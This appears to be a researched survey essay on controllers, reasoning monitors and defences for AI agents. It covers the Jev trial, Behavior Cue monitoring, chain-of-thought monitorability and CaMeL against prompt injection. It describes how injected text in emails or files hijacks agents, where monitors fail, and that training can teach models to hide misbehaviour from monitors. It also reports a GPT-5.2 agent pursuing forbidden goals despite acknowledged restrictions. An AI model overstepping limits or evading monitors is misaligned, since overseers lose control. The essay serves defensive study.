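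The evidence on pass rates is much weaker. Jev and no controller had the same pass rate, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 11.1 percentage points worse with Jev to 12.7 better. Results did change on three tasks. With Jev, the agent gained three passes on installing Windows 3.11, lost two on filtering JavaScript out of web pages and lost one on an image-recognition task. Chance probably played a large part, since the agent without a controller failed the Windows task three times in the trial after passing it in both preliminary attempts. Only three of the 21 tasks were of middling difficulty, where a controller has the most room to change the result. Vats had planned to use 30 to 40 tasks, and he concludes only that the pass rates show no evidence of a large drop.

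Jev cost 22% more than the placebo (95% interval 8% to 39%), with no detectable difference in pass rate. Vats attributes the extra cost to Jev's choices rather than to the act of intervening. The comparison supports this less firmly than he suggests, because Jev also intervened more often. The placebo copied its proportions from only 23 finish decisions and eight others, and in the trial Jev sent about 50% more verification messages than the placebo did. Across the four versions with a controller, the cost ratio rose with the number of these messages. A second placebo that matched the frequencies of Jev's decisions in the trial would show whether their content mattered too.

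### The 53 finish requests

Vats also measured the controllers' judgment separately from its effects. Without a controller, the agent requested to finish in 53 of its 63 attempts and ran into a limit in the other ten. Of those 53 attempts, 46 passed and seven failed. Vats later presented the recorded situations to each controller, without acting on the answers, and compared the answers with the final grades.

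Two measures describe such judgments. One, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Jev's AUROC over the 322 possible pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rules and 0.60 for the small language model.

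A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often attempts actually pass, and a model can rank attempts well without being calibrated. Suppose two attempts have true pass probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, and a model predicts 0.60 and 0.40. The order is right, but a rule that sends attempts back for verification when the prediction is below 0.5 would send back the second, although it is probably correct.

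Jev made this kind of error. Its average probability that a task was finished was 0.50, while 87% of the attempts had passed. It favoured accepting 24 requests and verifying 29, and 23 attempts in each group had passed. The ranking was informative, since the failure rate was 4% in the first group and 21% in the second. But acting on it meant checking 23 correct attempts to reach six faulty ones. Jev's choices were right 55% of the time, whereas accepting every request would have been right 87% of the time.

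The other two controllers asked for even more verification. Their counts below follow from the AUROC and accuracy figures that Vats reports.

| Controller | Requests accepted | Of these, passed | Requests sent back | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 24 | 23 | 29 | 23 |
| Rules | 19 | 18 | 34 | 28 |
| Small language model | 9 | 9 | 44 | 37 |

Jev led in ranking partly because the other two answered only yes or no. Converting Jev's answers to yes or no lowers its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.68. All these figures depend on just seven failures, but Jev's AUROC for finish requests was similar in the preliminary runs, at 0.77, so its ranking performance is unlikely to be due to chance.

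The wording of the question may explain some of the miscalibration. The option to finish was for cases where evidence in the transcript showed the requirements were met, and the option to verify was for cases where evidence was missing. Jev saw only the last five commands. If the agent had tested its work earlier, the evidence was missing from the summary, and "verify" was a reasonable answer to the question as worded. Vats still scored the answer as a prediction that the attempt would pass.

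Jev's calibration has also drawn criticism outside this trial. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no general-purpose model can be calibrated for every user, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. If two companies define spam identically but receive different amounts of it, Jev still gives both the same probability for the same message. He also cites an experiment in which Choice questions, which Vats used, were much less well calibrated than Noul questions on the same problem. In an interview with Huxiu, *对话Jev创始人* (2026), TypeSafe's chief executive admits that Jev's calibration still has clear room for improvement.

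Molas recommends using Jev's outputs to rank cases and converting those outputs into probabilities with a few hundred of one's own labelled examples. Some uses need only the ranking. For example, AI Engineer describes a recruitment company that has Jev score 6,000 candidates for a job and passes the top 2,000 to another model. The scores can be too low for this use as long as the order is right. An agent's controller has no list to sort, because it must decide on each finish request as it arrives.

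Recalibration would have stopped most of the unnecessary checks, but it would not by itself have made Jev useful. If every request in the lower group were scored at the group's true average of 0.79, a rule that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept them all, and the agent would behave as if it had no controller at finish requests. To do better, the controller needs a threshold based on how much extra work a check takes and how often it turns a failure into a pass. We can't measure how often that happens from the replay, because the agent did no further work after those requests.

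### Why no attempt was abandoned

No controller chose to abandon an attempt in any of the 315 trials, so the guard on abandonment had nothing to block. Abandoning a hopeless attempt was the only choice meant to save money directly. Vats also replayed 72 recorded situations from the other three triggers. No controller chose "abandon" in those either, although nearly two-thirds came from attempts that later failed.

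The rules never abandoned an attempt because they required four consecutive failures after 40% of the steps. The placebo couldn't abandon because it copied eight decisions Jev had made in development, and none of them was to abandon. Vats doesn't establish why Jev and the small language model held back. One possible reason is that an agent in serious trouble fits the descriptions of both "recover" (stuck repeating a failing approach) and "abandon" (very unlikely to finish within the budget). Another is that the summary listed steps and spending but not elapsed time, although many hopeless attempts ran out of time. Making Jev abandon more readily would not have solved the problem, because the probability it gave to "abandon" barely distinguished failing attempts from passing ones (AUROC 0.55).

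This mattered because failures were expensive. One task was to build the game Doom for MIPS processors. All 15 attempts failed, 11 at the time limit and four at the $1.00 limit. The agent without a controller spent an average of $0.95 on each of its three attempts, which together made up about a quarter of its total spending. Ending each attempt at half its cost would have reduced that total by about 13%. Terminal-Bench reports that agents have solved every task in the set, so the task is possible, but it was too hard for this agent within these limits.

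A low spending limit would end such attempts without requiring any judgment. Vats originally planned limits of 20 steps and $0.25, but these would have cut off five of the 44 successful preliminary attempts. A useful controller would have to recognise attempts that will fail accurately enough to let those five continue.

### From a judgment to an intervention

A controller with better judgment than Jev's can still intervene harmfully. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's attempt would fail. They used 7,636 steps from earlier attempts, each labelled with the attempt's final result. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure with enough confidence, the runtime either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's input.

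On HotpotQA, the best of these interventions left the success rate of an agent built on GLM-4.7 unchanged at 70.3%. Every intervention harmed an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1, and the least harmful lowered its success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. The same critic supervised both agents, and both had similar success rates without it. Most of the difference came from how the agents responded to being interrupted.

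Vasudev and colleagues describe this with three quantities. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a pilot with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, an agent built on Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. Because there were so few successes to spoil, the formula still gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the largest reliable gain was 2.8 points. At the 27% failure rate of Vats's agent, the same values of *r* and *d* would produce a loss of about 38 points.

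The formula also applies to the 29 finish requests that Jev would have sent back. Six of those attempts had failed and 23 were correct. If verification repaired three of the failed attempts but spoiled three of the correct ones, the number of passes wouldn't change. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend piloting about 50 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it, because developers can't infer *r* or *d* from the critic's accuracy alone. Vats likewise argues that developers should test controllers on total cost, against both simple rules and a placebo.

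His own trial covers one reasoner in one simple loop, one version of Jev, and one wording of the options and messages. He planned to repeat it with an open model but did not, because the services hosting the model ran it at different numerical precisions. The paper is a single-author preprint, though he has published the code and prompts. The trial is good evidence that this controller raised the cost of running this agent, but a different reasoner might make more mistakes when it requests to finish, which would give verification more to correct.

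The trial also did not test how well a controller would do if its training rewarded the results of its interventions. TypeSafe trained Jev to give calibrated answers to questions in general, and Vats did not adapt it to his agent. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* was trained on outcomes, but only to predict them, and its training did not penalise interventions that spoiled good attempts. MetaCtrl's training does, and similar training might teach a terminal agent's controller which finish requests to leave alone. It would not teach the controller to abandon attempts that are likely to fail unless the reward also penalised the cost of failed attempts.

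## Behavior Cues: reasoning marked so that a monitor can steer it

MetaCtrl and Jev had to work with whatever text the reasoner produced. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) instead trained the reasoner to write cues, fixed markers placed immediately before particular behaviours in its chain of thought. A monitor outside the model can find the cues by text matching, without interpreting the reasoning. The runtime can also insert a cue to trigger the corresponding behaviour.

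They used three cues:

- "Answer" comes before the model's working answer, which is the answer it would give if its reasoning ended there.
- "Continue" comes before further reasoning.
- "Stop" comes before the end of the reasoning.

The model should write "answer" at the start, so its first working answer is a guess made without reasoning. It should write "answer" again only when its working answer changes. On a math problem, it might guess 12, write "continue", work through some algebra, change its answer to 18 and write "stop".

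### Training on the reasoner's own unfinished answers

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, and GLM-Z1-9B, which always reasons. They let each model reason normally about the training tasks, then cut its reasoning at the end of each paragraph, added a sentence saying that it was out of time, and recorded its answer. They inserted these answers and the cues into the original reasoning wherever the answer had changed, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They kept reasoning that ended in wrong answers so that any change in performance would come from the format rather than from training on better reasoning.

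Cutting reasoning short in this way is called forced answering, and it can reveal the model's answer well before it appears in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, forced answers matched the model's final answer much earlier than a monitor could find it in the chain of thought. With DeepSeek-R1, this gap nearly disappeared on the harder GPQA Diamond questions, where the model was still working out its answer. The "answer" cue should therefore be most informative to a monitor when the reasoner has settled on an answer but keeps writing.

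Neither prompting alone nor reinforcement learning produced the format, because ordinary models tend to repeat any answer already in their text. Cui and colleagues demonstrated this by taking 100 reasoning chains from a cue-trained model, cutting each off at the second working answer, and having an ordinary model continue them. The ordinary model repeated the first answer 73% of the time, although the same reasoning had led the cue-trained model to a different one.

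The amount of fine-tuning also affected the results. Versions saved early in training didn't use the format and scored worse than the original model. Those from the middle used the format and did at least as well as the original, while late ones still used the format but lost ability. A developer who wants cues without losing accuracy therefore has to stop training at the right time.

### Accuracy, and whether the behaviour follows the cue

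To test whether the cues can control a model, Cui and colleagues sampled 200 points per model where it was about to write "continue" or "stop", and substituted the opposite cue. They counted "continue" as obeyed if the model wrote at least one more working answer, and "stop" as obeyed if it ended its reasoning immediately. The table also gives each model's score before and after cue training. The tests are the AIME contest; Cookingworld, a text game about preparing a meal; and Hazardworld, a game about avoiding dangerous squares, scored by average reward.

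| Reasoner | Test | Score before → after | Obeyed "continue" | Obeyed "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 62.5% → 69.2% | 30.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cookingworld | 53.3% → 56.7% | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hazardworld | 2.3 → 2.4 | 97.0% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | AIME 2025 | 54.4% → 56.7% | 34.4% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Cookingworld | 36.6% → 46.7% | 75.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Hazardworld | 1.3 → 1.3 | 87.0% | 98.0% |

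No score fell, so cue training seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all, on these tests. The gains are less certain, because the paper gives no margins of error and Qwen's 6.7-point gain on AIME amounts to two problems out of 30. The training tasks came from the same three families as the tests, so these scores would not show a loss of ability on other kinds of tasks.

The cues controlled behaviour unevenly. In Cookingworld, an inserted "stop" ended the reasoning little more than half the time, and almost never at the first working answer, where stopping would have saved the most. Cui and colleagues think the models had learned to associate stopping with certain actions and a certain length of reasoning. On AIME, the models kept reasoning after an inserted "continue" only about a third of the time. When they did, Qwen's answer never changed and GLM's changed in 16% of cases, so a monitor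 that forces more reasoning there will mostly get more text and the same answer. The "answer" cue was also an unreliable signal in these cases, because it should mark a changed answer but often introduced the same one again.

A model can also obey an inserted cue without reporting honestly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers need separate evidence that reasoning is visible and that it reflects what drove the model's answer. A cue makes a working answer visible, but the model might have given a different answer if its reasoning had ended there. Cui and colleagues could check this with forced answering on the trained models, but they report no such comparison. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) builds a similar check into training. It teaches the model a second role, an observer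 that answers questions about the model's behaviour, and scores the answers against behaviour sampled from the model.

### Cutting wasted reasoning

For the efficiency experiment, Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a monitor to decide when the reasoner should stop. The monitor was Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, which made it weaker than the models it supervised. It could output only "continue" or "stop". In deployment, the runtime would insert the monitor's choice into the chain of thought. For the experiment, the researchers used recorded chains instead so that they could compare every decision with how the chain ended.

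They tried three versions of the monitor on AIME. The first evaluated the reasoning after every paragraph, and the second only at each "answer" cue. Both received the problem and the reasoning so far, with the cues and working answers removed to prevent fixation. The third received only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them.

The monitor's reward depended on whether the chain would eventually reach the correct answer. If it would, the monitor received 1 for stopping at the answer the reasoner would finally give, plus up to 0.2 for stopping early, and −1 for continuing past the chain's natural end. If it would not, the monitor received 1 for stopping anywhere, plus the same bonus for stopping early. A small reward for continuing kept the monitor from learning to stop every time.

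This reward favours giving up only when failure is likely. Let *q* be the chance that the chain is a dead end, and suppose that stopping a chain that would have succeeded earns nothing. Ignoring the small reward for continuing, stopping immediately earns at most 1.2*q*, while waiting for the last answer earns about 1, so stopping immediately is better only if *q* is above about 0.83.

The monitor that judged every paragraph soon fell into useless behaviour. The one that judged at the cues learned to follow the reasoning and stop it just before it would have ended anyway, which saved few tokens on dead ends. The one that saw only the working answers couldn't do this, and it removed up to 50% of the wasted tokens. The pattern of working answers therefore seems to differ between successful chains and dead ends.

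That figure is half of what a perfect monitor could save, not half of all the reasoning. If a chain of 10,000 tokens first reaches the correct answer after 6,000, only the last 4,000 are wasted, and removing half of them shortens the chain by 20%. If a chain never reaches the correct answer, nearly every token counts as wasted, and stopping early only produces a wrong answer sooner. The reasoners abandoned a correct answer less than 3% of the time, so reasoning after reaching one rarely changed the result. But the monitor has to guess when the reasoner has reached the correct answer, and the experiment ran only once.

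As with MetaCtrl, shorter reasoning could leave less for a safety monitor to read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA Diamond. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that such training mostly preserved monitorability. An advantage of stopping at a cue is that it removes only the end of a chain and does not train the reasoner to compress the rest.

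### Language-model monitors missed too much

The safety experiments use Hazardworld, a grid where the agent must collect a ball, a box and a key. The agent sees only nearby squares and must follow an instruction, such as avoiding water or staying at least one square away from lava. About 61% of the squares inside the grid contain a hazard, and about 21% contain the kind the agent must avoid. If it breaks the instruction more often than the scenario allows, it receives no reward.

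Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, to classify stretches of reasoning as leading to a safe or an unsafe action. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The table shows the score during training for reasoning with cues and for ordinary reasoning.

| Training tokens (millions) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
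|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with cues (%) | 58 | 12 | 60 | 33 | 63 | 55 | 36 | 45 | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| F1 without cues (%) | 39 | 40 | 39 | 35 | 43 | 41 | 31 | 22 | 30 | 49 | 48 |

Cues helped at nine of the eleven points, but neither version of the monitor was good enough to deploy. With cues, training raised the monitor's score by only two percentage points from start to finish. The best result, 66%, looks partly lucky because scores swing between neighbouring columns. A monitor at that level might miss a third of the unsafe actions. If an agent proposed three unsafe actions and the monitor's errors were independent, it would catch all three only about 29% of the time.

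Cui and colleagues conclude that the base model can't make this judgment without reasoning. They did not test a larger monitor or one that could reason, but other studies have also found language models unreliable in this role. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models on detecting misbehaviour and found them far from reliable enough for realistic deployment. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), monitors missed little misbehaviour but often raised false alarms. Qwen3-14B scored 54.7% for over-sensitivity because it reacted to suspicious wording instead of actual misbehaviour.

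Training that is more specific about timing helps somewhat. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter monitor to choose between "continue", "ask" and "stop" before each of an agent's actions executes. They labelled the step at which a risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. The reward favours continuing before the risk is visible, asking for clarification between that point and the policy violation, and stopping by the last step at which the harm can be prevented. To teach the monitor not to intervene needlessly, they paired unsafe trajectories with harmless versions that differ in one detail, such as whether the recipient of some data has permission to see it.

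Across five test sets, the monitor's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53.0 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open model. For example, a monitor that caught 75% of violations and flagged 22% of safe cases would score 53.

### One move under the rule-based monitor

Cui and colleagues then replaced the language-model monitor with a rule built from the outcomes of actions in the training games, which classified actions with an F1 of 99.54%. Whenever the reasoner writes an "answer" cue, the runtime extracts the proposed move, applies the rule, and stores the move if it is safe. If the reasoner's final move is unsafe, the runtime substitutes the last safe one. If it has stored none, the agent does nothing that turn.

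In an invented example turn, the agent must avoid water. The ball is two squares to the right, with water in between, and the square above the agent is empty.

1. The reasoner begins with "answer" and guesses "up". The rule finds the move safe, and the runtime stores it.
2. The reasoner writes "continue", works out that the shortest way to the ball is to the right, and changes its working answer to "right". The rule finds this unsafe, so "up" remains the stored move.
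3. The reasoner writes "stop" and chooses "right".
4. The runtime sends "up" to the game instead.

The agent stays out of the water and can look for a way around it. If "right" had been its only working answer, it would have stood still. But the rule checks only whether a stored move is safe, and a move that the reasoner considered and dropped may not be useful.

In the experiment, over 80% of the chains that ended with an unsafe action contained an earlier safe one that the runtime could use. The results over 30 test scenarios were:

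| Agent | Success | Reward, with zero for exceeding the limit | Raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 2.35 | 4.86 |
| Qwen3-8B with cues | 46% | 2.45 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-8B with cues and the rule | 96% | 3.99 | 3.99 |

The number of successful scenarios rose from about 14 to 29. Raw reward fell because the unsupervised agent earned much of its reward while breaking the instruction. The unsupervised agent with cues averaged a reward of 4.64, of which 2.19 came from scenarios in which it exceeded the limit. Detours and turns spent standing still may also have reduced the supervised agent's reward.

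### How much of the gain comes from the rule

Training the reasoner to use cues left its success rate at 46%, so the cues alone did not improve safety. The rule alone determined what was safe, and this was unusually easy because the test scenarios had new layouts but the same combinations of constraints as the training scenarios from which the rule came. A rule that detects nearly every forbidden move can keep an agent within its limit whether or not the chain of thought contains cues.

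The cues supply the move that replaces an unsafe one. Ordinary reasoning could supply one too, although Cui and colleagues claim it can't. The runtime could cut an ordinary chain at each paragraph and force an answer, as they did to create their training data, although this would take extra computation. It could also reject the unsafe move and have the reasoner try again. Cui and colleagues ran the rule only with the cue-trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 50-point gain came from the rule and how much from the cues. A fair test would pair the same rule with an ordinary reasoner and compare standing still, trying again and forcing an answer as responses to an unsafe move.

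One advantage of depending on the rule is that it also checks the final move, so a misleading cue can't get an unsafe action past it. At worst, the agent loses a good replacement. A language-model monitor that relied on the cues to learn what the reasoner intended would lack this protection.

Outside a game, a developer can write this kind of rule for some actions, such as saving files only in a certain folder. But a simple rule lacks the facts needed to judge whether an email discloses something its recipient shouldn't see, and the language-model monitors did badly at a much easier judgment. The format also suits only short answers, because an agent can repeat "up" several times in its chain of thought, but not a long program. Cui and colleagues suggest having the model record longer answers in a separate document.

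### Monitoring without special markers

Other methods do not change the reasoner. *Step-Tagging* (2025) uses a small separate module to label each paragraph by type as the model writes it, and can end the reasoning when one type occurs too often. *TRACES* (2026) uses the same labelling to stop early and save computation. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), a monitor reads each finished paragraph along with everything before it, and halts the reasoner if it finds a fault. These methods work with any model whose reasoning the developer can read, but the outside module has to infer from the text what a cue would mark explicitly.

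Anwar and colleagues do train the reasoner, but without markers. Their method has the model write several chains of thought for the same prompt, each with its own output. It then rewards a chain *z* that leads to an output *o* by

log *p*(*o* | *z*) − log (average of *p*(*o* | any of the chains)),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help anyone predict the answer. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain, since it could otherwise raise its reward by inventing a private code.

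On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this training raised the better text monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe responses from 63.8% to 74.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The monitor gained about five points on two similar test sets. A probe did better than either text monitor before and after training, reaching 80.2% on HarmBench, so the text still left out some of the useful information in the model's internal activity.

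Training that shapes a chain of thought can teach a model to hide misbehaviour, as earlier work found when it rewarded reasoning that satisfied a monitor. Cui and colleagues therefore taught the cues by imitation and applied reinforcement learning only to the monitor. This protection could disappear if a developer later trained the reasoner with the monitor running, since the reasoner might learn to write provisional answers that keep the monitor from intervening.

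OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents models' weak control over their own reasoning text as reassuring, but training models to write cues might strengthen that control. Anwar and colleagues used GPQA to test whether their own training had this side effect, and found no meaningful increase in control after accounting for length. Cui and colleagues report no comparable test for cues.

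## CaMeL and a learned safety filter: two ways to restrict tool calls

Most tool calls take more information to judge than the Hazardworld rule needed. Whether an agent should send an email depends partly on where the address and the attachment came from, and whether it should buy something depends partly on which bills are due later. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where the arguments of each call came from. ReGuard, a small trained model, predicts what a call will lead to and substitutes another action if the predicted result is harmful.

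### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in outside data as an instruction. An agent that reads emails, web pages or shared files receives their text in the same input as the user's request. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that no known method reliably makes a language model follow instructions in one part of its input while treating another part only as information. Whoever wrote the outside text may therefore be able to make the agent misuse any of its tools.

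Developers can train a model to give outside text less authority, filter the text before the model reads it, or mark it as untrusted. These defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but they all rely on a model behaving as intended. Willison argues that a filter catching 99% of attacks is still inadequate, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%.

Safety guidance has a similar weakness. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 900 high-risk tasks that included an explicit restriction or a signal to stop. The agent continued towards the forbidden goal in 63% of them. Adding packaged safety skills lowered this only to 58% or 59%, depending on the package. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another way to reach the goal.

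The alternative is to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper recommending this approach by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, and the researchers accept that this makes the agent less useful.

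### Two models and an interpreter

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CaMeL, builds on an arrangement of two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, while the quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name and never receives their contents.

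In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the new value inherits the old one's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a security policy for that tool.

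Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A simplified version of the program would be:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, format=email)
document = fetch_document(name)
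send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The request passes through these checks:

1. The privileged model writes all five lines before the agent opens the notes. It knows only the request and the tool descriptions, so nothing in the notes can add a line or change the order.
2. The interpreter checks the policy for finding notes, which would normally allow it. It runs the search and tags the result as coming from the notes file.
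3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address. The interpreter rejects the address if it doesn't have the form of an email address. Both values inherit the tag from the notes.
4. The interpreter checks the policy for fetching documents and retrieves the file. The document's tags record who may read it, and that its name came from the notes.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient. A typical policy allows the call only if the recipient is trusted, or has permission to read the attachment. If Bob's address is on the user's approved list, the email goes out. If not, the runtime can ask the user to approve it.

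The last check deals with a weakness in the 2023 arrangement. If the notes contained the wrong address, by mistake or because an outsider had changed them, the program would run the same five lines but send the document to the wrong person. Separating the two models protects the plan but not the values that pass through it, which the tags and policies protect.

The separation can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model then never receives the notes.

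### Fewer completed tasks and more tokens

AgentDojo, the usual test for such defences, simulates office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that attackers try to make the agent pursue through injected text. The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in that paper's evaluation. One was in a task that required the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case that CaMeL excludes from its guarantee. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program counted the quotation as a successful attack.

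Other researchers have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) used all four groups of tasks. Garby and colleagues ran only the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's policies switched off and then on. Some of their runs under attack did not finish, and the table counts only those that did.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
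|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Kairos, all tasks, policies on | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all these tests but left most tasks unfinished when its policies were on. The competing systems completed many more. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29. Kairos completed 84.6% of tasks, and 1.3% of attacks on it succeeded. Each comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who had more reason to tune their own design than CaMeL.

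The banking results separate the effect of the plan from that of the policies. With policies off, five of 622 attacks succeeded across the two models. Turning policies on stopped all five but reduced task completion by about 30 percentage points. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so it would generally fail even without policies. The benchmark therefore understates how much policies would help against an attacker who targets the values inside a plan. The size of the drop in task completion is uncertain, because with only 16 different tasks the margins of error are around 25 points.

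Some of the loss seems unavoidable with strict policies of this kind. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a separate system that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it.

In other cases, the model fails to write an adequate program. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of CaMeL's low attack rate came from runs that were secure but didn't finish the user's task. The programs were valid but incomplete, for example because they left out a required final action. *MetaPermit* used CaMeL as supplied, with one model, so better instructions or a different model might have reduced these failures.

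CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task as an agent with no defence. It used the most tokens of all the defences tested. These figures exclude tool descriptions, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### What the guarantee excludes

CaMeL's central guarantee concerns control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines control-flow integrity as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the meeting is tomorrow, send a reminder". Untrusted data can influence which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one.

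An agent can keep to its plan and still produce a bad result. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, misleading text on the page can make the summary wrong. Policies can restrict who receives the summary, but they don't check whether it is true. False data can also make the program take a branch that the user would not have wanted in the actual circumstances.

Some requests require the agent to follow instructions from outside data. If a user tells the agent to open a file and carry out the instructions inside, tracking the file's origin cannot establish whether those instructions are legitimate. A strict policy will block the task, and a lenient one will let anyone who can edit the file direct the agent.

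Someone also has to write correct policies and maintain them. When the policies don't settle a case, the runtime prompts the user, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users may tire of these prompts. Willison welcomes the design but is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter loses track of some indirect dependencies, so a value can appear trusted or public when it isn't. They also note that the loop for restarting failed programs runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks what the failures reveal. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers call formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

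Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label, and used the proof-checking software Lean to verify a theorem about it. Roughly, the theorem is that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer sees, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. Their banking agent, Randori, works within this language with its checks always on. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

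Much of Randori's advantage in completed tasks comes from a command called "endorse", which lets a program mark an untrusted value as trusted. Without it, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. Both successful attacks used the task of paying a bill according to a file, and removing the command blocked them. Randori therefore has the same tradeoff between usefulness and security as CaMeL, but its endorsements appear in the program, where a reviewer can find them.

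### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't hold when they do. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a main agent calls specialised agents as if they were tools. Each agent treats the message it receives as its user's request. If the main agent puts text from an outside source into that message, the next agent's privileged model treats the text as trusted. Outside data then reaches a planner even though both agents have followed CaMeL's rules.

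Their proof applies to any such system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, provided that users can make ordinary requests in which one tool's result becomes another tool's input. In every system of this kind, some request will cause an agent to plan from untrusted data. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough to protect the system.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and named values, which only the running program and the quarantined model can open. The interpreter rejects any call whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags as they pass between agents. For example, an email agent might receive the instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient, without its privileged model seeing either.

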